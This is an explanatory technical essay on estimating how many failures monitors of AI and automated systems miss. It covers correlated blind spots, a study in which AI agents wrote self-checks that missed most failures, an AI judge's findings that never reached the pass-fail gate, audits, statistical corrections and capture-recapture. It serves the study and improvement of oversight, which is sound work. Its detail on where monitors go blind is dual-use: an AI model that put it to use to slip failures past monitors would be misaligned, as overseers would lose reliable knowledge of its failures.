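Suppose the monitor logs no failures in *T* hours. If failures occur at rate λ and the monitor has the same independent chance *s* of catching each one, the chance of an empty log is e^(−*s*λ*T*). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/(*s**T*), compared with 3/*T* for a perfect monitor. To show a rate below 1 in 1 million hours, an operator needs 3 million hours without a logged failure if the monitor is perfect, 3.75 million if it catches 80% of failures, 7.5 million if it catches 40%, and 30 million if it catches 10%.

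More testing can therefore compensate for a weak monitor, but only if the operator knows *s* and the misses are independent. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight studied the problem under weaker assumptions in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (1992), with a journal version titled *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing* (1994). They found that the usual analysis gives too much confidence when some failures go unobserved. Testers may still be able to establish a very low bound on the failure probability, but they may not be able to reach the level of confidence they want in that bound.

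To see why, suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor is blind to whatever kind of failure the system has, and that otherwise it catches every failure. The chance that a system with failure rate λ produces no alarm in *T* hours is

0.1 + 0.9e^(−λ*T*).

The second term shrinks as testing continues, but the first stays at 0.1. A system that misses its target therefore has at least a 10% chance of passing, however long the test, so a test with no recorded failures can never give more than 90% confidence. At 85% confidence the bound is about 2.9/*T*, so an assessor can still support any target by testing for long enough, but no length of test can support a target at 95% confidence.

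Suppose one monitor has a 90% chance of detecting every failure and a 10% chance of detecting none, while another has a separate 90% chance of detecting each failure. Both catch 90% of failures on average. If a system fails 100 times, the second monitor will almost certainly flag some of the failures, but the first has a 10% chance of missing all 100. To interpret an empty log, an assessor therefore needs to know the monitor's average sensitivity and whether it misses failures at random or misses whole kinds of failure.

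A Bayesian assessor may end up more than 90% sure that the system is good, but only by starting with a favourable prior. If a monitor that may be blind to failures reports none, the odds that the system is good increase by at most a factor of ten. An assessor who started 80% sure, or at odds of 4 to 1, could reach at most 40 to 1, which is about 97.6%.

Ammann, Brilliant and Knight thought the assumptions needed for unlimited confidence were unlikely to hold in practice. They concluded that this kind of testing is likely to be useful only where very high confidence isn't required. Strigini and Littlewood later included procedures for imperfect oracles in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), which they wrote for the European Space Agency's suppliers.

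### Why a system and its monitor can fail on the same inputs

A monitor may miss a system's failures because both depend on the same information. If a car's software fails to detect a pedestrian because fog obscures the camera image, a monitor that uses the same camera will probably miss the pedestrian too. An AI judge built on the same language model as the agent it checks may accept a false statement for the same reason the agent made it.

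The monitor and the software it checks may also share a mistaken requirement. For example, a monitor that checked the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software against its requirements would have recorded no failure in either crash.

Building the monitor separately reduces missed failures less than one might expect. One of the oracle designs in Strigini and Littlewood's guidelines runs a second program written for the same task and compares the two outputs. The comparison raises no alarm when both programs give the same wrong answer. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), different programmers made the same logical mistake.

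People can miss the same failures as a system if they treat its output as ground truth. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives the example of Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office operated from 1999. Its discrepancies led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices. Staff logged and audited the accounts for years, but the audits relied on Horizon's own figures.

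Tests of the monitor can also mislead an operator when the same sessions are hard for both the model and the monitor. Suppose the operator plants failures in ordinary chatbot sessions and finds that an AI judge flags 90% of them. In real use, 9 out of 10 failures happen in long, confusing sessions, where the judge flags only 20%. The judge therefore catches 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20%, or 27%, of real failures. An operator who assumes it catches 90% will estimate a failure rate less than a third of the true rate.

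A monitor's sensitivity is an average over the kinds of failure that a system produces, so it can change even if nobody changes the monitor. Suppose a system has 10 failures per million hours, of which 8 are of a kind the monitor always flags and 2 are of a kind it never flags. If developers use the log to find and fix the causes of all 8, the true failure rate falls from 10 to 2. But sensitivity falls from 80% to zero, so the log is empty even though failures still occur.

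### A better controller can have a less effective monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in a simulated driverless car. They trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. They paired each version with the same safety monitor, a conventional program that applied the emergency brake when it detected an obstacle too close ahead. The monitor used lidar, a laser sensor that the driving network did not use.

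The researchers tested every version on 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each trip ran first without the monitor. If the car crashed, they replayed the same actions and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds, to see whether it would have prevented that crash. They defined the monitor's coverage as the share of crashes it prevented. Coverage is stricter than sensitivity because the monitor has to both detect the hazard and stop the car in time.

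The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor, 2nd → 5th | Coverage, 2nd → 5th | Crashes with monitor, 2nd → 5th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
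| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the fifth version drove more safely than the second without the monitor, but crashed more often than the second when both had the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to step in, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were ones the monitor couldn't handle.

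With twice as many vehicles, the mean distance between interventions rose from 1.9 to 3.3 kilometres. An operator who counted successful interventions as anomaly events would have reported progress, even though the crash rate rose by 18%.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the controller and monitor together whenever the learned part changes. Engineers would prefer to measure the controller's hazard rate and the monitor's coverage separately and multiply them, because this takes far less driving than testing the whole car, but it can underestimate the crash rate. In this experiment, multiplying the fifth version's crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor had failed to prevent for the second version would have given 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels, but the measured rate was 0.174.

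The controllers in this experiment drove very badly. Even the fifth version crashed about once every two to three kilometres without the monitor, and the researchers warn that their numbers do not carry over to real cars. The design also ignored crashes that a monitor might cause, such as rear-end collisions after unnecessary braking. Further training did not consistently make the monitored car less safe, and with the monitor, the fifth version was still much safer than the first. The experiment shows that a better controller can make the whole car less safe, but not how often this happens.

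### Agents that write their own checks

AI agents can now write both a program and the checks meant to show when it has stopped working. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested how well such checks detect failures. Agents wrote programs for five tasks and improved them over several rounds by studying their mistakes. The programs then ran without an AI model watching. The agents also had instructions to write down what each rule in the program relied on and to add a check for it at every step.

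The researchers then changed the environment but kept each task possible. They counted a failure when a program's performance over ten trial runs, as measured by an independent score, fell below half its original level. They counted the failure as missed if the program's own checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of those runs.

They compared the checks with detectors outside the program. One was an outcome rule, which raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half the program's normal average. Another, the general monitor, learned the usual range of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raised an alarm when a new run fell outside that range. The table shows the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

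| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks (95% interval) | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 52% (32–71%) | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55% (13–91%) | 9% | 18% |
| Adding and removing servers for a simulated online service | 25 | 64% (29–92%) | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld, compiling a daily report from several apps | 28 | 89% (64–100%) | not available | 61% |
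| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

If an operator's log came from a monitor that missed 89% of failures and raised no false alarms, the reported mean time between failures would be about nine times the true value.

One of the Seaquest programs shows how a check can miss a total failure. The player steers a submarine and rescues divers, and the program checked that the number on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. It did not check whether rescues were still happening. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again, so the check was never triggered and no alarm sounded as rescues fell to zero.

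Changing the alarm threshold didn't solve the problem, because the checks didn't cover the quantities that had changed. When Cao and colleagues kept the programs fixed and added checks on 32 recorded quantities chosen at random, the share of missed failures fell to 4% in Seaquest and in the server task, and to 15% in Kangaroo.

Codex also wrote much better checks when it knew what they were for. In a further experiment, the instructions included an extra paragraph explaining that only a broken check would call the agent back. In new Seaquest programs, the share of failures missed fell from 69% to 6%, and all 16 programs now checked that rescues kept happening. In new AppWorld programs, the share fell from 95% to 0%, because the checks compared the answers to separate requests. The same paragraph helped three open-weight models little or not at all, and their checks still missed 84% to 100%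 of failures.

The outside detectors had weaknesses too. The outcome rule needs an outcome that the program can observe while it runs, and an AppWorld program can't check whether its report is correct. The general monitor often raised alarms when nothing was wrong. In the two arcade games and the server task, it raised alarms in 52% to 69% of cases where the program kept working despite a change, and in Craftax it did so on 68% of days with no change. An operator who counted its alarms as anomaly events would miss few failures in most of these tasks but would record many events that were not failures.

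A missed failure can also last much longer than a detected one. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day Seaquest runs in which the environment changed during the first few days and the program failed. The program achieved 35% of its normal results if nobody called the agent back to repair it. It achieved 46% when its own checks could call the agent, and 86% when the agent was available on the day of the change. A failure that went unnoticed for a week would not appear in a log that counts events.

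The experimenters caused the failures by changing the environment, so the percentages missed are not estimates for agents in ordinary use. Outside Seaquest, each task's percentage comes from three to six programs, so the intervals are wide. Even in Seaquest, 5 of the changes accounted for 187 of the 295 failures across all program formats. For AppWorld, the researchers chose the definition of failure after two earlier definitions had produced too few failures to study. They fixed that definition before repeating the experiment with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of failures. The AppWorld result is the firmest of the five because of this repeat.

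### Notes that never reached the gate

A monitor can detect a failure that is never counted. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each conversation, and an automatic gate gave a final pass-or-fail verdict. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but a person who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

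The judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood what the customer wanted, used the brand's tone of voice, and personalised the service. It could also note suspected bugs. It had no category for mistakes in the cart's contents or for orders placed without the customer's clear confirmation.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice. The gate passed all 220 conversations. Its developers had not connected it to the judge's notes or scores, so it could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule for a particular turn.

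The gate failed 121 of the 381 conversations in an earlier set, every time because the agent had not replied. A mean time between failures based on this gate would have measured outages, like the figure Mishra and colleagues calculated from ChatGPT's status page.

A stated safety figure therefore depends on the sensitivity of the whole path from failure to log. This is the chance that the monitor notices a failure, times the chance that it files a noticed failure correctly, times the chance that a correctly filed failure enters the count. If these chances are 90%, 80% and 50%, overall sensitivity is 36%. For defects in the ordering agent's answers, the last chance was close to zero, so a judge that noticed more defects would barely have changed the gate's verdicts. An operator also can't correct a count of zero afterwards by scaling it up.

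The judge also had trouble detecting some defects. Zhang and colleagues found it better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, than problems that required comparing several turns. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reader has to compare the allergy with the items ordered earlier to evaluate the agent's response. In another batch, the automatic system captured only 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found.

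Zhang and colleagues conclude that faulty routing explains most of the misses. Their evidence is good but incomplete, because they sorted the notes by keyword and no one checked whether each note described a real defect. The routing fault itself is certain, since they confirmed it in the software.

The count of 23 is less certain because it comes from a single analyst, who recorded only problems that recurred. Careful readers also miss defects. When two people independently reviewed 80 other conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Reviewers can also report too many defects. In another batch, a second reviewer confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected issues. The test program that produced the conversations deliberately included many difficult orders, so real customers would probably encounter these defects less often.

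### Incidents that people reported first

Records from large services show how often people notice problems before monitors do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automatic monitors reported the rest. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in other services.

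Part of the difference came from the services' immaturity, since nearly half were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were also adapted from tools for conventional cloud services. Those tools can track response times and error messages, but they may miss a model that quickly returns nonsense without an error message. Users often reported these cases.

Of every 100 reported incidents, monitors reported about 62, of which 55 were real, and people reported about 38, of which 36 were real. An operator who counted only monitor alarms would have recorded 62 events when there were at least 91 real incidents, and would have reported a mean time between events about 1.5 times as long as the true one.

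This calculation assumes that the monitors would never have detected the incidents that people reported. People may have reported some of them before the monitors could detect them, in which case 38.3% is too high an estimate of the share the monitors missed. Incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed would make the estimate too low, and no one knows how many there were. The data also come from one company and end in early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the monitors in use today.

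*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites the 38.3% as evidence of gaps in automatic monitoring. It adds that providers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread widely, and must then depend on reports from the people affected. For example, a hiring tool that slightly underrates one group of applicants may never make a decision that looks wrong on its own. An applicant who sees only their own rejection may also find nothing to report.

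Bajaj collected 36 documented incidents from court records, regulators' files, company reports, academic papers and the press, and classed 19 (53%) as silent. In these cases no alert sounded, and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation system itself, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. A second person checked how Bajaj had sorted 20 incidents by type of failure, but only Bajaj judged which incidents were silent.

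Bajaj argues that relying on public sources did not produce the high share of silent failures, 53%, because none of the four infrastructure failures was silent. But those four show only that some kinds of failure are easier to detect than others. The mix of incidents still depends on what courts, regulators and journalists chose to document. A failure that an alert stops within minutes seldom ends up in court, so public records probably include too few detected failures. They also omit failures that nobody has discovered, so the true share could be higher or lower.

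## How can missed events be estimated?

A monitor's log does not include the failures the monitor missed, so estimating their number requires evidence from outside the log. An operator can have people read unflagged sessions, correct the flag count for the monitor's error rates, plant failures to see how many the monitor catches, or compare the results of two detectors run on the same sessions.

### Random audits of unflagged sessions

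Suppose an operator runs a million chatbot sessions, and people read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged sessions contain a failure. The million sessions could still contain about 1,000 missed failures.

If the monitor correctly flagged 100 failures in the same million sessions, its sensitivity could be from 9% (100 / 1,100) to 100%. Showing that it missed no more than 10 would require auditing 300,000 sessions and finding no failures. Estimates are also imprecise when an audit does find failures. For example, three failures in 3,000 sessions give an estimate of 1,000 missed failures per million, with a 95% interval from about 200 to 2,900.

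Like monitors, readers can miss failures. If they recognise only 60% of the failures they see, 3,000 clean audits leave room for about 1,700.

A small number of audits can detect failures when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of the audited work fails, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 1 in 1,000 fails, reaching the same chance takes about 4,600 audits. Under the proposal, auditors would have wide discretion over what to examine, but some audits would be random or spread evenly across teams so that the results can show trends.

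### Auditing risky cases more often

Auditors can find more failures by reading risky cases more often, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this daily at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a given policy.

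The system picks each item with a probability proportional to its views times a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the calculation divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection. A small constant added to every score gives even the safest-looking items a chance of selection. With the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone.

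Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues tested the method on invented data. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased that share to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. When the researchers made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

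Risk weighting helps much less with failures that look safe. Suppose the million unflagged sessions contain 100 missed failures, and a risk score places 80 of them among the riskiest 10,000 sessions. Auditors read 2,000 of those sessions and 1,000 of the other 990,000. They should find about 16 failures in the risky group, each representing five, so they estimate 80. But they have a 2% chance of finding any of the other 20. If their 1,000 audits of safe-looking sessions find no failures, those sessions could still contain almost 3,000. If they had spread all 3,000 audits evenly and found no failures, there could be at most about 1,000 overall.

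The stated margin of error can also be wrong when failures are rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses machine-learning predictions so that people have to label fewer cases. On one set of rare events, its confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

### An audit of five million crash reports

An AI model can read many more unflagged cases than people can, so people need to check only the ones it picks out. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used this approach to count Texas police crash reports that mentioned a pregnant person involved in the crash. Search terms matched 6,840 of about 5 million reports from 2017 to 2025, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of them.

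The model screened a random sample of 499,306 unflagged reports for ones the search terms had missed and picked out 45. People checked 42 candidates and confirmed 14. Scaling this up to the whole state gives an estimate of about 148 missed reports, so the search terms had caught about 97% of the total.

The estimate assumes that the model found every missed report in its sample. Rafe and Das explain that a random check could not test this, because reports the model overlooked were too rare to turn up in a sample of practical size. Instead, people read 1,446 reports, concentrating on those the model had nearly selected, and found no pregnancies, though one report was unclear. There could still be up to about 133 more cases statewide among the nearly selected reports. The check provides little evidence about reports that the model rejected with high confidence.

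An audit of records also can't find events that nobody recorded. Rafe and Das used birth statistics to estimate how many pregnant drivers would be expected to have been in crashes. The police reports mentioned at most 3.1% of that number in any year. An audit of chatbot transcripts likewise can't find harm that happens after the conversation, for example when a user acts on false medical advice.

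### Correcting the count for known error rates

If the operator knows the monitor's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the number of flags can be converted into an estimate of the number of failures. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose *F* of *N* sessions contain a failure. The monitor flags a share *s* of those, and a share 1 − *c* of the rest:

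flags = *sF* + (1 − *c*)(*N* − *F*) = (1 − *c*)*N* + (*s* + *c* − 1)*F*.

Solving for *F* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

*F* = [flags − (1 − *c*)*N*] / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose a monitor with 60% sensitivity flags 1,200 of 1,000,000 sessions. The estimated number of failures depends heavily on its specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms per million acceptable sessions | Estimated failures |
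|---|---|---|
| 99.88% | 1,200 | 0 |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | 334 |
| 99.95% | 500 | 1,170 |
| 100% | 0 | 2,000 |

Raising specificity from 99.90% to 99.95% more than triples the estimate. If specificity is below 99.88%, the formula gives a negative number of failures. Sensitivity matters much less here. At 99.90% specificity, reducing sensitivity from 60% to 50% raises the estimate only from 334 to 401.

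*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for its estimator. When failures are rare, a mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate distorts the estimate far more than an equal mistake in sensitivity. At 334 failures per million, the distortion is about 3,000 times as large.

Most tests of monitors contain too few safe runs to measure specificity this precisely. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor on 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs. The monitor caught 72.8% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the safe ones. Even if it had flagged none of the 68 safe runs, the test could have shown with 95% confidence only that its specificity was above about 96%. Showing that it was above 99.95% would take about 6,000 safe runs without a false alarm.

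Precision, the share of flags that are correct, doesn't carry over from such tests either. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that precision depends on how common bad cases are, and benchmarks contain far more of them than real use does. In the test with 81 unsafe runs, 59 of the monitor's 63 flags were correct. With the same error rates, only about 1 flag in 240 would be correct in a million sessions with 334 failures.

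Epidemiologists had this problem in 2020 with a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. About 1.5% of participants tested positive, but the test had also been positive for 3 of 371 samples known to be negative, or 0.8%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) calculated intervals for the true share of people with antibodies in several ways, and all but one interval included zero. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found two peaks in the posterior distribution for that share, one at zero. Standard approximations for the margin of error can miss the second peak and so understate the uncertainty.

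The operator can avoid much of this difficulty by reading the flags. If specificity is 99.90%, about 200 of the 1,200 flags are real failures, and if it is 99.95%, about 700 are. A random sample of 200 flags would be enough to tell these cases apart. The operator can then divide the number of real failures among the flags by the sensitivity to get the total number of failures. Rafe and Das similarly applied the Rogan-Gladen correction only to reports that their search terms had flagged, about 78% of which were relevant. If they had applied it to all 5 million reports, a tiny error in specificity would have implied more false positives than real cases.

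Reading flags doesn't help estimate missed events when a monitor flags nothing. If the monitor also raises no false alarms, the formula gives an estimate of zero failures whether the monitor catches 60% of them or 1%. Only the upper bound on the number of failures changes, and if sensitivity is zero, the formula becomes 0/0 and there is no upper bound.

### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference corrects an AI judge's results without estimating its sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random sample of the cases that the judge has also labelled. The estimate is

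failure rate = judge's flag rate on all cases − (judge's flag rate in the sample − true failure rate in the sample).

The part in brackets is the judge's average error. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these estimators with Rogan-Gladen on simulated data sets of 2,000 cases, of which people labelled 20 to 200. When the judge had 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by *s* + *c* − 1, which is only 0.2 for such a judge, so it multiplies random errors by five. With only 20 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased.

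Chen and colleagues then used AI judges to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's. They gave the estimators human labels for 10% of the comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, too wide to be very informative. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true value about as often as intended. Intervals based on the judges' uncorrected labels never contained the true value in some cases.

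These results favour PPI++, but they come from common outcomes, with true rates between 10% and 90% in the simulations and near 50% in the chatbot comparisons. PPI++ helps much less when failures are rare. Suppose people label 3,000 random sessions in the earlier example, where 334 sessions per million contain a failure and the judge has 60% sensitivity and 99.90% specificity. The sample will contain about one failure. The human labels alone give a standard error of about 330 per million. Basic prediction-powered inference raises it to about 610, because the judge's false alarms add noise, and PPI++ lowers it only to about 320.

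Shen and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by restricting the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, this lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%. Separating cases by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. But if the range is wrong, the estimate can have a bias that more data won't remove.

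A judge's error rates can also depend on the system it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI judges to grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma. With that judge and a single set of error rates for both models, the Rogan-Gladen estimate placed Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly placed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 15 points. An operator who updates a model should therefore measure the monitor's error rates again before comparing the new version with the old one.

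### Planting known failures

Measuring a monitor's sensitivity takes many real failures, and random audits find very few, so the operator can plant failures instead. Suppose the operator mixes 200 sessions with known failures into ordinary traffic, unmarked, and the monitor flags 120 of them. Its sensitivity to the planted failures is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 67%. If people confirm 200 natural failures among the other flags, the estimated total of natural failures is 200 / 0.6, or about 333. The operator leaves the planted failures out of any published count.

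The operator has to follow each planted failure through to the final figure. For example, giving faulty conversations directly to the coffee-ordering agent's judge would not have revealed the disconnected gate.

Planted failures may be easier to catch than natural ones. People plant the failures they can think of, and developers probably designed the monitor to catch many of the same ones. Testers also tend to choose clear examples so that nobody can dispute the right verdict, while many natural failures are ambiguous or depend on something said much earlier. If the monitor catches 60% of planted failures but only 20% of natural ones, the 200 confirmed flags imply 1,000 failures, not 333. Testers can also bias the estimate the other way by planting unusually subtle failures.

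Dobi and colleagues warn that a test set chosen for convenience gives the wrong error rates if risky or widely viewed items are harder to label. They avoid this by drawing test cases from the same random sample as the items they are measuring. That is difficult when the sample contains hardly any failures, and impossible before deployment, when natural failures don't yet exist. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) warns that evaluators who rely on staged failures before deployment can reach the wrong conclusion about a monitor.

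Operators can partly check for this bias by running the monitor on natural failures found in other ways, such as through complaints or audits, though these include only failures that somebody could notice. Reporting sensitivity separately for each kind of failure also helps, because an average can hide differences as large as those between the tasks in the Codex experiment.

### Comparing two detectors

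Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete counts. Biologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one detector finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If the detectors work independently, it should also have found 30% of all failures, so its 30 failures imply a total of

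40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together, the two detectors recorded 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 failures out of an estimated 100, so they missed about 42. A standard correction for small counts lowers the estimated total to 97, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129.

The estimate is too low if both detectors tend to find the same failures. Suppose there are 100 failures, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. The first detector finds 36 obvious and 4 subtle ones, and the second finds 27 obvious and 3 subtle ones. If they work independently within each group, they would both find about 16.5 of the same failures, compared with 12 if they were independent overall, and the formula would give a total of only 73. If neither detector can find subtle failures, the estimate leaves them out completely.

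When detectors specialise in different failures, the estimate is too high. If the same counts of 40 and 30 had only 6 failures in common, the estimate would be 200. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the first detector's 40 findings were false alarms that the second did not share, the correct calculation would be 30 × 30 / 12, or 75.

The operator can't calculate how dependent the detectors are from the counts alone, because the calculation also needs the number of failures that both detectors missed. The operator can instead estimate that number under several assumed levels of dependence. Statisticians measure dependence with an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent detectors and higher when they tend to find the same failures. Multiplying the independent estimate by this ratio gives the number of missed failures. In the first example, a ratio of 2 would mean 84 missed failures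 instead of 42, and 142 failures in total.

The two people who reviewed 80 of the coffee-ordering agent's conversations found defects in 15 and 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 they found between them. That is probably too low, since both readers could easily miss a subtle defect. According to a review cited by Rafe and Das, the two assumptions that fail most often are that detections are independent and that every case is equally likely to be detected.

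### Counting agent actions that no log recorded

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether capture-recapture could estimate how many actions by AI agents, such as changes to a customer's order, went unrecorded. The experiment replayed saved agent sessions and kept three records of them: a log from the program making each request, a log from the program receiving it, and the final state of the data and outgoing messages. A separate ledger, which the estimator never used, held the true number of actions.

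In each run of the main experiment, the two relays that carried the logs stopped together for 15 to 45 seconds, so both logs lost actions. The final state did not show actions that later actions had undone or overwritten. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from both logs and the final state. The estimator treated the two logs as one list and the final state as a second.

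Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 that broke technical rules fixed in advance, mostly because requests went out late. In 269 of the other 277 runs, or 97%, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions. The lower confidence limit on that share was 94.4%, above the 90% required in advance. If all 23 excluded runs count as misses, the result is 269 of 300, and the lower limit falls to 85.7%, below the required 90%. But 20 of the 23 had left complete records, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those. Most of the excluded runs happened when the laptop running the experiment had gone to sleep or was on battery power, so excluding them probably did not make the estimator look much more accurate than it is.

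Without the final state, the two logs gave an interval that contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and an estimate that was 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had lost actions in the same outage, so their overlap was little help in estimating what both had missed. The final state worked as the second list because it showed nearly the same share of the actions that both logs had lost (59.6%) as of the others (60.4%).

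That match depended on the sessions starting at different times, so that an outage hit some near the beginning and others near the end. The final state showed 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session and 81% of those from the last fifth. If all the sessions had started together, an early outage would have removed mostly early actions, which the final state was also less likely to show, and the estimate would have been too low.

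Theodoro also tested a related estimator in a simulation that deleted records from complete logs. With exact matching and records lost one at a time, about 95% of the intervals contained the true number. The table shows how far that share fell in other conditions.

| Condition | Intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|
| Records matched by what the action did, without an exact identifier | 89% in one environment, 40% in another |
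| Scripts carried out many actions that no log listed separately | 76% |
| A log lost all of a script's records together | 47% |
| Losses were 20% higher for actions the final state could not show | 19% |
| Logs lost actions in blocks of 12 | 56% |

The output showed no sign of these failures. The intervals were barely wider than normal even in the case where only 19% of them contained the true value. When losses came in blocks, an interval that allowed for variation between sessions brought the share of correct intervals back to 95% in the same environment.

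Theodoro derives six conditions for relying on such an estimate:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If there is one, the operator can simply read the total.
2. An exact identifier links different records of the same action.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One of the records is of a different kind, as the final state was.
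5. That record shows the actions that the other logs lost as often as it shows the rest.
6. The confidence interval allows for losses in blocks.

An operator has to check these conditions by reviewing how the system and its logs work, because they cannot tell from the estimate when one of them fails. The live experiment met all six at once, but it used a single set-up and reused the same sessions across runs, so the runs were not fully independent.

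The experiment counted actions, whether or not they were failures. Counting failures the same way would be harder. An operator could compare two different kinds of records, an AI judge's flags and users' complaints. But the fifth condition would require users to be as likely to complain about a failure the judge missed as about one it caught, which is unlikely if both tend to miss subtle failures.

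## Can the figure improve while the system stays the same?

Even an operator who detects every event has to decide which events to count and how many hours or miles to include. Changing either decision can improve the figure while the system behaves exactly as before. Such an improvement is a measurement artefact, because it comes from how people detect, define or report events.

### Sixteen times better with the same robots

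Suppose the operator with 3 anomalies in 1,000,000 hours runs warehouse robots, which were idle for half of those hours. The monitor raised 24 alarms, all correct. The table shows how the operator could get from 24 alarms to a mean time of 333,000 hours. Each row adds one choice to those above it.

| Choice | Events | Hours counted | Mean time between events, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every alarm during working hours | 24 | 500,000 | 20,833 |
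| Merge alarms less than ten minutes apart | 12 | 500,000 | 41,667 |
| Raise the score at which an alarm counts | 6 | 500,000 | 83,333 |
| Count only events in which a person had to step in | 3 | 500,000 | 166,667 |
| Add the idle hours | 3 | 1,000,000 | 333,333 |

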